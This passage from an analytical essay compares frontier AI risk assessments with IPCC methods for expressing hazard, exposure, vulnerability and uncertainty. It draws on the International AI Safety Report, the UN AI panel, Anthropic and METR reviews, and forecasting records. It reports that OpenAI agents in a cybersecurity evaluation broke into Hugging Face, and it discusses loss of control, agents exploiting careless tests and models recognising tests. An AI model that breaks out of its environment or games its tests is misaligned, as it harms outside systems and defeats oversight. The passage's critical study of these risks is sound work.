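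The frameworks also differ on what is vulnerable. Gandhi and colleagues apply the term to a society, while Novelli and colleagues apply it mostly to the people a system affects. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), a machine-readable vocabulary for documenting AI systems, follows an international standard in which the AI system itself can have vulnerabilities. A model that users can easily talk out of its safety rules is vulnerable in that sense, but for a hospital attacked with its help, the model is part of the hazard. Assessors should therefore always state whose vulnerability they mean. They could also easily count the same fact twice if they follow Novelli and colleagues, who treat human oversight as a response and a lack of oversight as a vulnerability.

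### Protecting people without changing the model

The best argument for separating hazard, exposure and vulnerability is that it draws attention to ways of reducing risk besides changing the model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument without using the three determinants. It compares restrictions on AI models to cutting carbon emissions, and changes in the rest of society to climate adaptation.

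They divide adaptation according to when it interrupts the harm. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into revealing their passwords:

- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. The company could keep its staff's names and contact details off the internet.
- Defence makes the use less likely to succeed. The company could train its staff to recognise such emails and let only a few people open the most sensitive files.
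- Remedy limits the damage after a success. The company could keep some false documents on its servers, so that a thief could not be sure which ones were real.

In the IPCC's terms, hiding the contact details reduces exposure, while training staff and planting false documents reduce vulnerability. None of these measures requires the developer to do anything.

Bernardi and colleagues expect restrictions on models to work less well as AI gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As more organisations become able to build a capable model, it becomes more likely that one of them will release it without safeguards. Restrictions also block good uses. For example, a model that refuses to discuss viruses because the answers might help a terrorist can't teach medical students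 about them.

These frameworks do not claim that any particular measure works, and the evidence is still thin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and planning for AI-assisted cyberattacks, but calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers some information on where to start. It surveyed 272 experts, who rated how vulnerable seven groups of actors and 14 sectors of the economy were to 24 AI risks.

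A developer could misuse the argument by focusing on a hospital's old software after criminals use the developer's model to shut the hospital down. Reporting the hazard separately helps, as it does with climate change, because the developer must state what its model can do before discussing anyone else's defences.

### Attackers choose their targets

An attacker, unlike a flood, looks for the most weakly defended target. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, does the same if someone tells it to find a way in. In these cases the hazard depends on exposure and vulnerability, so an assessor can't estimate the hazard first and then multiply it by the other two.

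Suppose a region has 100 clinics with old software, and criminals attempt ten attacks a year. An attack on an unpatched clinic succeeds half of the time, and an attack on a patched one succeeds 10% of the time. Each success costs the clinic $1 million. The table shows the expected yearly loss if the attacks fall at random, like floods, and if the criminals choose:

| Clinics patched | Attacks fall at random | Criminals choose |
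|---|---|---|
| None | $5m | $5m |
| 80 of 100 | $1.8m | $5m |
| All | $1m | $0 |

Patching 80 clinics achieves nothing if the criminals attack the other 20 instead. Patching all 100 may reduce risk by more than the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability predicts, because the criminals may stop attacking. Suppose each attempt costs them $50,000 and a success earns them $300,000. If they earn an average of $150,000 per attempt on an unpatched clinic but only $30,000 on a patched one, attacking patched clinics loses them money, so they give up. Military strategists call this deterrence by denial.

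AI could undo that deterrence. If an agent cuts the cost of an attempt to $20,000, attacking patched clinics becomes profitable again, even though the agent is no better at breaking in than the criminals were. A capability evaluation that measured only the agent's success rate would miss the lower cost.

One reply is that the IPCC treats the determinants as interacting and does not multiply them either. Schiaffonati and colleagues have adopted a similar approach in their work on AI. They now study how one hazard can trigger another, make it more probable, or speed up or dampen its effects, and how vulnerability changes as this happens.

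The main example is an insulin pump whose AI has learned one patient's blood sugar patterns. The patient develops a second illness, too mild to notice, which changes those patterns. The pump then gives the wrong dose, which speeds up the complications of diabetes. The patient has also come to trust the pump and checks it less often, which makes the error more dangerous. An assessor who looked only at the pump's accuracy during testing would have missed all of this.

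This reply only partly answers the objection. Nobody in the insulin example is trying to cause harm, and an assessor cannot predict from a list of interactions what a criminal will do when 80 clinics improve their defences. That prediction requires an explicit assumption about the attacker's aims, costs and knowledge, which a probabilistic model of an attack can include. Splitting risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability is still useful because it shows where the assumption belongs. An assessor who writes "vulnerability has fallen" should also say whether attackers can switch to other targets.

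### One model for attack and defence

Unlike an earthquake, an AI model can also reduce vulnerability to the hazard it contributes to. A model that finds software flaws increases the hazard of cyberattacks when criminals use it, but reduces vulnerability when software owners use it to repair those flaws. A high score on a test of finding flaws therefore does not show whether the model makes cyberattacks more or less harmful overall.

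The risk from a new model depends a lot on whether defenders or attackers get it first. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that defenders could use the most advanced models to fix flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker, widely available models. But a fix helps only those who install it, and a clinic without technical staff may take months to do so. Meanwhile, an attacker can read the published fix, work out the flaw and use it against those who haven't installed the fix.

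The IPCC's Working Group I dealt with a milder version of this problem when it adopted the neutral term "climatic impact driver" in place of "hazard". AI assessors could use "capability" in the same way, reporting what a model can do and calling it a hazard only in a scenario that names who is using it and against whom. This would take little effort, and it would stop developers from using a model's help to defenders as a reason to omit its help to attackers from the report.

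### When nobody is out of reach

Separating hazard, exposure and vulnerability is least useful if people lose control of AI altogether. If a system far more capable than people acted against them, everyone might be exposed and every defence might fail. Exposure and vulnerability would then be the same in every scenario, and only the hazard would be worth estimating. Liu and colleagues accepted this for a few enormous hazards, such as a physics experiment that made the Earth's surroundings uninhabitable. Gandhi and colleagues left loss of control out of their framework because researchers had not yet defined it well enough to measure how prepared a society is for it.

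Loss of control might also come gradually. Bernardi and colleagues describe companies, governments and armies that hand over more and more decisions to AI because it seems faster or better. Exposure depends on which decisions they have handed over, and vulnerability depends on whether anyone can still notice a bad decision and reverse it. Both differ greatly between a firm that lets AI schedule meetings and an army that lets it choose targets. Governments can reduce both, for example by barring AI from some decisions or requiring human approval and audits.

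These measures may weaken as AI improves. If its work becomes too complex for people to check, institutions may turn to AI auditors, which would make the defence depend on the same technology as the hazard. An assessor should state whether they mean a gradual or a sudden loss of control. If it is gradual, they can start assessing exposure by listing the decisions that AI already makes without review. In a sudden loss of control, they can treat everyone as exposed and concentrate on the hazard.

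## How published frontier AI assessments express risk and uncertainty

Frameworks that use hazard, exposure and vulnerability describe how people could assess AI, while published assessments show current practice. Four questions help compare that practice with IPCC reports. Do the assessors define their probability words? Do they rate the evidence separately from the likelihood? Do they report disagreement? Do they consider whom AI could harm and how badly, or mainly what a model can do?

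### Ordinary words in the International AI Safety Report

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition of the International AI Safety Report for policymakers who face what they call an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The report's executive summary mostly expresses uncertainty in ordinary words.

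Several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because testing "could not rule out the possibility that they could meaningfully help novices" develop biological weapons. Readers can't tell from this wording whether the tests found signs of real help or were too short or too easy to settle the matter. They also can't tell how much help is "meaningful" or how large the remaining chance is, since "could not rule out" can describe a one-in-a-million chance or a one-in-three chance. The sentence also omits what else a novice would need, such as a laboratory and materials, and how well a health service would cope with an attack.

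The IPCC's Working Group I used almost the same phrase about sea-level rise approaching 2 metres, but it included a likely range and labelled the warning "low confidence".

Bengio and colleagues also write that it is "plausible" that AI progress will slow or plateau by 2030, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. These possibilities cover nearly every outcome, so calling them all plausible doesn't help a minister choose which to plan for. The 2026 edition adds scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions, to describe the range of outcomes more specifically.

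According to the report, at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and the share of the population that uses AI ranges from over 50% in some countries to probably under 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. These figures measure exposure to some harms, such as bad advice from a chatbot, but not exposure to a cyberattack or an engineered pathogen, which could affect people who have never used AI.

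More than 100 experts contributed to the report, but the chair has final responsibility for it, and the text does not necessarily represent any particular contributor's views. The list of contributors therefore doesn't show how many of them would accept a given sentence.

### One agreement rating for a whole report

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a mandate to document both consensus and disagreement. Its *Preliminary Report*, released in July 2026, mainly warns that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Neither the report's executive summary nor its main chapter on the evidence defines a scale for confidence or likelihood. The panel's 40 members instead declare a "broad consensus" on the report as a whole, and no member has to endorse every point.

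This amounts to a single agreement rating for the whole report. A reader can't tell whether all 40 members accept a particular finding or ten dispute it. The last chapter lists gaps in the evidence, but a rating beside each finding would be more useful, because an official who looks up one finding may never reach the list.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) also warns that, as AI systems gain more agency, "the risk of losing control of one or more AI agents grows significantly". The sentence doesn't give a starting level or a period, or specify whether the probability or the damage grows. It also covers outcomes as different as losing control of one agent for an afternoon and losing control of thousands permanently. Under the IPCC's 2010 rules, it would have needed at least a confidence level or ratings of evidence and agreement.

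The panel handles uncertainty better when it discusses particular studies. In one study of research-engineering tasks, AI agents did better than people on those of up to two hours but succeeded less often on eight-hour ones. Models had improved since that study, so the panel called the results "a floor, not a ceiling". From this wording, readers can see that the results probably understate what newer models can do. A label such as "medium confidence" would not show the direction of the error.

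Its treatment of jobs shows what an agreement rating could add. One study found a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel interprets the contrast as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the results might also differ because the researchers studied different workers or used different methods. An IPCC author would first have rated the agreement, probably as low, and then offered institutions as one explanation.

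The panel pays more attention to exposure and vulnerability than the developers do. It reports that women are the vast majority of targets in deepfake pornography, and that an estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. It also reports that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data, and that countries in the global South often have less capacity to cope with misuse. A scam in East Africa might use local languages and mobile payments that safeguards designed elsewhere don't cover. The same people would then face a larger hazard and be more vulnerable to it. On catastrophic harm, however, the panel writes mainly about capabilities and weak controls, and much less about who would suffer.

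### Loss of control and corporate responsibility

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, the UN panel made the incident the subject of its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. According to quotations in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026), the panel wrote that some experts consider human marginalisation or extinction plausible, while others dismiss these outcomes as "highly unlikely". The panel added that "no reliable estimate" of their likelihood is available.

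An IPCC author might have written "limited evidence, low agreement", which means much the same. But the brief doesn't specify how many experts hold each view, and "highly unlikely" could mean 1% to one expert and one in a million to another. A government might spend heavily to prevent a 1% chance of extinction but ignore a one-in-a-million chance.

The brief names three conditions for loss of control: an AI system with a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it to do so. In the IPCC's terms, the goal and the capability are both part of the hazard, but the environment is harder to classify. It includes the access a developer gives its agents and the monitoring that might stop them, which are partly hazard and partly response. It can also include the defences of outside organisations, which are part of their vulnerability. In the July incident, "environment"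 would cover the weaknesses in both OpenAI's test environment and Hugging Face's systems, although different people had to fix them.

As in UNDRO's formula, there is no risk if any condition is missing. But the conditions aren't independent, because a more capable agent may escape an environment that contained a weaker one. They also describe only whether people lose control, so an assessor would still need to consider exposure and vulnerability to estimate the resulting harm.

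Tucker and colleagues think the brief draws attention away from the company. In their view, the agents had a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They object to phrases such as "agent activity caused Artifactory to fail" (Artifactory is a system for storing software) because these shift blame away from the people who built and deployed the agents. They also argue that liability for corporate misbehaviour is reason enough to act, without relying on disputed claims about catastrophe.

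The brief does discuss companies, attributing the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" about training, evaluation and deployment. It also describes liability as an established way to make those responsible pay, but warns that causation and reasonable care are hard to settle for advanced AI. Tucker and colleagues are more persuasive about the brief's emphasis than about the cause of the incident. OpenAI could have both designed a careless test and trained agents that exploit careless tests, in which case fixing only the test would leave the agents just as likely to exploit another one.

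According to the Los Angeles Times, California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, so a court may now consider who was responsible. The panel could answer much of the criticism by stating who controls each condition. The developer trains the model and decides what access to give it, while outside organisations control only their own defences.

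### What "low" means to Anthropic

Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophe from its models in words. It described the risk from misalignment, where a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, as "very low but not negligible" in one of its earlier assessments (Anthropic) and "very low, but higher than for previous models" in a later one (Anthropic). In August 2026 the company raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It accepted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

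These ratings show that the risk has risen, but not whether it rose by 10% or tenfold. The IPCC's likelihood scale would not solve this, because all three ratings might fall within its lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", which covers 0 to 1%. If Anthropic's estimate had risen from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the IPCC term would have stayed the same. A scale for AI catastrophes would need several terms below 1%.

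Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, supports the misalignment rating with eight claims. The headings of these claims express probabilities in words, from "very unlikely" through "somewhat unlikely" to "likely", without numbers. In some claims, Anthropic describes "expected harm" as "low". Expected harm combines probability with severity, so "low" and "unlikely" are not interchangeable in this argument.

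One claim is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour generally and that Anthropic has not noticed. This rating combines four arguments and is stronger than the rating from any one of them. The company's tests of its current models and its experience with earlier ones each support a rating of "unlikely". A review of the actual training and experience with deliberately harmful training processes each support a rating of "somewhat unlikely".

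That is possible, but it depends on how independent the arguments are. Suppose that someone starts at 50%, that either "unlikely" argument alone would lower the probability to 25% (odds of 1 to 3), and that either "somewhat unlikely" argument alone would lower it to 40% (odds of 2 to 3). If the four are independent, the odds multiply:

1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/81

This is a probability of about 5%, which most people would call very unlikely. But if all four arguments assume that models behave the same way in tests as in ordinary use, together they may provide little more support than the best one alone, which leaves the probability near 25%. One limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. With a separate rating of the evidence, readers could judge how much to worry about this.

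The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. The review may catch gaps in the reasoning, but it is hardly independent, because the report assesses Claude models.

None of the eight headline claims concerns who would suffer from a catastrophe or how well they could cope. In its February report, Anthropic also judged risk by its models' capabilities and its own mitigation measures (Anthropic), which are hazard and response in the IPCC's terms. This is understandable, because a developer can change its models and safeguards more easily than it can change a hospital's computers. But the resulting "low" risk rating may depend on unstated assumptions about the rest of the world.

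### When the safeguards were off

Anthropic's rating for biological and chemical weapons shows how much a verdict can depend on the response. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a gap that the company disclosed in August. Between May 2025 and April 2026, filters meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on its human feedback platforms, where people converse with models and rate their answers. The setting that turned them off also turned off the logs. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

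Anthropic then used one of its models to check every message that people had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which testers tried to obtain harmful answers, and 62 came from other sources. The company concluded that its February verdict had been too favourable.

The models had not become more capable in the meantime. The assessors had overestimated the response, meaning the safeguards, and a rating of "very low" or "low" combines the response with the other parts of the risk. Rating the safeguards separately would not have revealed the fault, but it would have shown readers how much the overall rating depended on them. Constantin's figure of 50,000 people counts those who could have misused the model, so in the IPCC's terms it affects the hazard rather than the exposure, which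 would be the number of people a weapon could reach.

### Thresholds and the EU's code of practice

OpenAI and Google DeepMind organise their assessments largely around capability thresholds. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI asks whether a model has reached "High" or "Critical" capability in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI therefore describes severity more clearly than most assessors do, but its definition doesn't include the probability of the harm.

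A threshold is useful to a company because crossing it can trigger an action, such as tighter security. Outsiders learn less from it, because a model described as "below the threshold" may be nowhere near it or only a month of training away from crossing it, and the description doesn't show how sure the testers were. Burning embers diagrams use transition zones to show how close a risk is to the next level, and confidence ratings to show how sure the assessors are.

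Companies also differ in what they test and how they describe the results. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of the risk from misaligned agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which participated. When separate teams rate their confidence, one team's "high" may be another's "medium". Using a single assessor for all four companies reduces this problem.

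The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) goes further towards a common format. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, and its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. Signatories commit to estimating the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk (roughly, a large-scale risk from these models) and to explaining their reasoning in a report to the EU's AI Office.

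The code lets companies express their estimates in words or numbers. Its examples range from a single word such as "moderate" to a percentage range paired with an amount of damage in euros. It doesn't define the words, so two companies could both report "unlikely" and mean different probabilities. It lists sources of risk that include a model's number of users, the balance between attack and defence, and the vulnerability of the people affected. A company that follows the code should therefore consider more than the model's capabilities, but it doesn't have to rate hazard, exposure and vulnerability separately.

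### METR checks a rating

In its August report, Anthropic also kept its rating of the catastrophic risk from automated research and development, in which AI speeds up the building of more capable AI, at "low", but with less conviction than before. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) links the reduced conviction to the company's best tests, on which models now score too well for the results to be very informative.

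METR examined this judgement using a private version of the report and other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also thinks it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold", a level of acceleration that Anthropic's policy treats as a sign of danger ahead. The two judgements are compatible because an early warning should come before the risk is high, but the word "low" alone does not convey that warning.

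*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding 2 "seems plausible". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

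The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to 2 and how uncertain Anthropic was. Under the IPCC's rules, the company would have had to choose a term for the probability of exceeding 2, perhaps "about as likely as not" or "unlikely". Either would have been more informative than "not yet".

METR was more explicit about its own uncertainty. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Brinsa adds that "most" of the METR staff who had worked on the assessment held this view. Readers therefore have a central estimate, a range and some indication of agreement, although "most" could mean six in ten staff or nine in ten.

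Five days after METR's review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The filing doesn't show whether the July models had already crossed the threshold, but it makes METR's warning look reasonable.

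### How independent the checks are

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The table shows where a traceable account of the kind the IPCC requires would have gaps, which is better than hiding them but can't replace the missing evidence.

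The terms of such reviews vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Readers know that it did neither, and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, only because the reviewers disclosed this. In the later review of automated research, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR had the right to reveal whether it had done so.

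Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers (Anthropic). This makes it harder for managers to pick a friendly reviewer, but the trust is still part of the company's governance.

Reviews can also improve a report. METR reviewed the February report's section on automated research, then published the original and updated versions of its review with a list of the differences (METR, 2026). It expected Anthropic to make the revisions to the public text that the updated review anticipated. This resembles the IPCC's practice of publishing reviewers' comments with the authors' replies, though here one organisation reviewed the text instead of hundreds of experts and governments.

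The main differences between the assessments are as follows:

| Assessment | Likelihood | Strength of evidence | Disagreement | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, executive summary | Ordinary words such as "plausible" | Described case by case | No count of experts for each finding | Capabilities, harms and safeguards |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, preliminary report | Ordinary words such as "may" | Described case by case, with a list of gaps | "Broad consensus" on the whole report | Capabilities and effects on people and countries |
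| UN panel's thematic brief | No estimate for the worst outcomes | States that no reliable estimate exists | Describes opposing views | Goals, capability and environment |
| Anthropic, August report on misalignment | Graded words without numbers in the headline claims | A list of limitations | Reviews by METR and by Claude | Models and the company's safeguards |
| METR, November assessment | A central estimate and a range | A table of evidence it could and could not discuss | The view of "most" staff involved | Pace of AI progress at one company |

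### Reasons to do without formal scales

There may be good reasons for these assessments not to use scales like the IPCC's, including the speed of AI progress. The UN panel reported in July that the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test covering many subjects, had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 74.2% with tools. The two scores may not be strictly comparable, but ratings negotiated at the IPCC's pace would be out of date.

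The speed of AI development is a stronger reason to avoid long negotiations than to avoid ratings. The UN panel could limit its ratings to its ten or so most important findings and date each one. It already plans to publish thematic briefs between its annual reports, and it could use them to revise ratings when the evidence changes. Dated ratings would also show how quickly the experts' views were changing, as Anthropic's changes from "very low" to "low" roughly do.

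Secret evidence is harder to rate. The UN panel notes that companies largely design their own safety tests, and that government experts mainly receive the data that developers choose to share. Rating evidence as "limited" whenever outsiders can't see it would understate what METR learned from Anthropic's data. If the evidence were rated "robust", readers would have to trust a judgement they can't check. It would be more honest to rate the evidence and state separately how much of it is public.

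Few independent studies are also available, and a new model may have only the developer's tests and one outside review. When two reports rely on the same company data, their agreement may add little evidence. The UN panel adds that most research on AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking settings, so findings may not apply elsewhere even when many studies agree.

The IPCC's rules provide the label "limited evidence" for cases where evidence is thin. But a formal label can make a weak judgement look stronger than it is if readers assume a company's "high confidence" has the same backing as the IPCC's.

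## What expert surveys and forecasting records can supply

A company that wanted to call a risk "unlikely (0–33%)" would need a probability to support the term. Climate scientists can often calculate one from measurements or models, but many AI risks involve events that have not happened and that no model describes well, so the probability has to come from experts' judgement. Surveys show what experts believe, and records of past forecasts give some idea of how far to trust their judgement.

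### 272 experts and 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a Delphi study, which uses repeated anonymous rounds similar to those behind some of the IPCC's burning embers diagrams. From September to November 2025, the study surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round. Between rounds, participants saw charts of the group's answers and other participants' anonymous reasons, and could change their own ratings.

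The 24 risks range from discrimination and fraud to AI that pursues its own goals. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so 163 people rated the lack of transparency in AI systems but only 34 rated environmental harm. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. Someone who thought substantial harm was most likely might have put 10 points on "minor", 50 on "substantial", 35 on "severe" and 5 on "catastrophic".

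They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. These are the average probabilities of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest expected severity:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
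| Use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Races between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Even with mitigations, none fell below 5%.

It is hard to know what these numbers refer to, because harm could count as catastrophic in any of ten areas, for example through more than a million deaths, losses of at least $100 billion, or "authoritarian lock-in". A single bad hurricane can cost $100 billion, but that is a very different kind of event from one that kills a million people. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some AI-related harms already cost more than that every year. If two experts both answered 20%, one may have been thinking of an expensive wave of fraud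 and the other of an engineered pandemic. Catastrophic harm defined this way is not a well-defined outcome by the InterAcademy Council's standard, so it could not support a likelihood term even if the experts' judgement were excellent.

Readers also can't combine these estimates into an overall probability of catastrophe. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. If the experts were describing the same few disasters under different names, that chance could be close to 10%. The categories overlap, since an AI-designed bioweapon fits under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The researchers did not ask for a combined probability.

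### Vulnerability with exposure inside it

The experts also rated how vulnerable seven groups and 14 sectors of the economy were to each risk. The study's web page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, divides vulnerability into exposure and sensitivity. Exposure is how far a group's people, operations and assets "interact with or are dependent on AI systems". Sensitivity is how much the group would suffer if the hazard occurred.

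Since 2012, the IPCC has kept exposure separate from vulnerability, which it defines to include a lack of capacity to cope and adapt. The Delphi study puts exposure back inside vulnerability, as AR4 did, and does not mention coping. A high rating therefore can't show whether a sector uses a lot of AI or is easily harmed. The experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors, and gave low ratings to sectors that use less AI, such as agriculture and manufacturing. But a farm that uses no AI can still lose its electricity in an AI-enabled attack. The study's definition of sensitivity covers such indirect harm, but its definition of exposure lowers the sector's rating.

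Among the seven groups, users of AI and members of the public affected by it received ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk. Companies that supply computing power and data mostly received a 2. Developers were in between, because lawsuits and regulation can hurt them but they suffer less of the direct harm.

Experts agreed most at the top of the scale. They reached consensus on 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings, but on only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones. Part of this difference comes from the definition of consensus, which required 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and a majority to be exactly on it. If the median is 5 on a five-point scale, at least half of the answers must be 5, so the majority condition is already nearly met. This isn't true of a median of 3, because the answers can be spread out on both sides of it.

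### When a forecast is good

Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen as often as their probabilities imply. Of ten events that a forecaster calls 70% likely, about seven should occur. If only three do, the forecaster's probabilities were probably too high, and if all ten do, they were probably too low.

Ten events are too few for a precise check of calibration. If a calibrated forecaster gives each event a 70% chance, between five and nine of them will happen about 92% of the time. The count would usually fall in the same range if the true probability were 60%. With 1,000 events, the difference between 60% and 70% would be obvious.

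A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. Someone who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated but can't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

Groups of forecasters often do well on this test. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million forecasting questions and contracts with known outcomes. Forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. AI progress has been unusually hard to forecast.

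### Too slow on AI

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 domain experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting geopolitical events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the first 38 questions with known answers. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the actual results on three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, and experts had given 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. AI systems tend to improve on many tests at once, so these four underestimates are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

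General pessimism about technology doesn't explain the mistake, because the tournament's forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters did not beat the simple rule of projecting recent trends forward. The group's median was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the rule either. The rule had an advantage because many questions concerned slow changes or rare events that didn't happen. Still, anyone who publishes an expert forecast about AI should show the trend line beside it.

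Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The table combines this review with *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), in which two members of the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, checked the scenario's predictions for 2025.

| Forecasters | Error | Example |
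|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Much too slow | They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had reached $100 billion by July |
| General public | Much too slow | Their average forecast for a coding test at the end of 2026 was well below 23%, and AI scored 53% a year earlier |
| AI researchers | Too slow | The median researcher expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics around 2054, and OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026 |
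| AI company leaders | Slightly too fast | What they expected within six months typically took six to 18 |
| *AI 2027* | Too fast overall | By July 2026, measured progress was at about 75% of the scenario's pace |

Todd, who had been more optimistic about progress than most, made the same error. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 94% by September. The forecast was too low partly because Todd was unsure whether a recent acceleration would last, and partly because Todd treated a rise from 10% to 12% as the next step after a rise from 2% to 4%, when a rise to 20% would have been a better guess.

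Some forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, against an actual score of 40.7%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. According to Todd, most forecasters also correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Their main error was about what AI could do.

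Using AI forecasters would not avoid the problem. They now do about as well as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters, but not by a statistically significant margin. However, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

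### Catastrophes leave almost no record

A benchmark forecast can be checked within a year, but a catastrophe forecast is harder to test. Suppose one expert gives a catastrophe a 10% chance by 2030 and another gives it 1%. If it does not happen, the first expert gave that outcome a 90% chance and the second gave it 99%, so the result favours the second by a factor of only 1.1, which is very weak evidence. If it does happen, the result favours the first expert by ten to one, but too late for the forecast to be useful.

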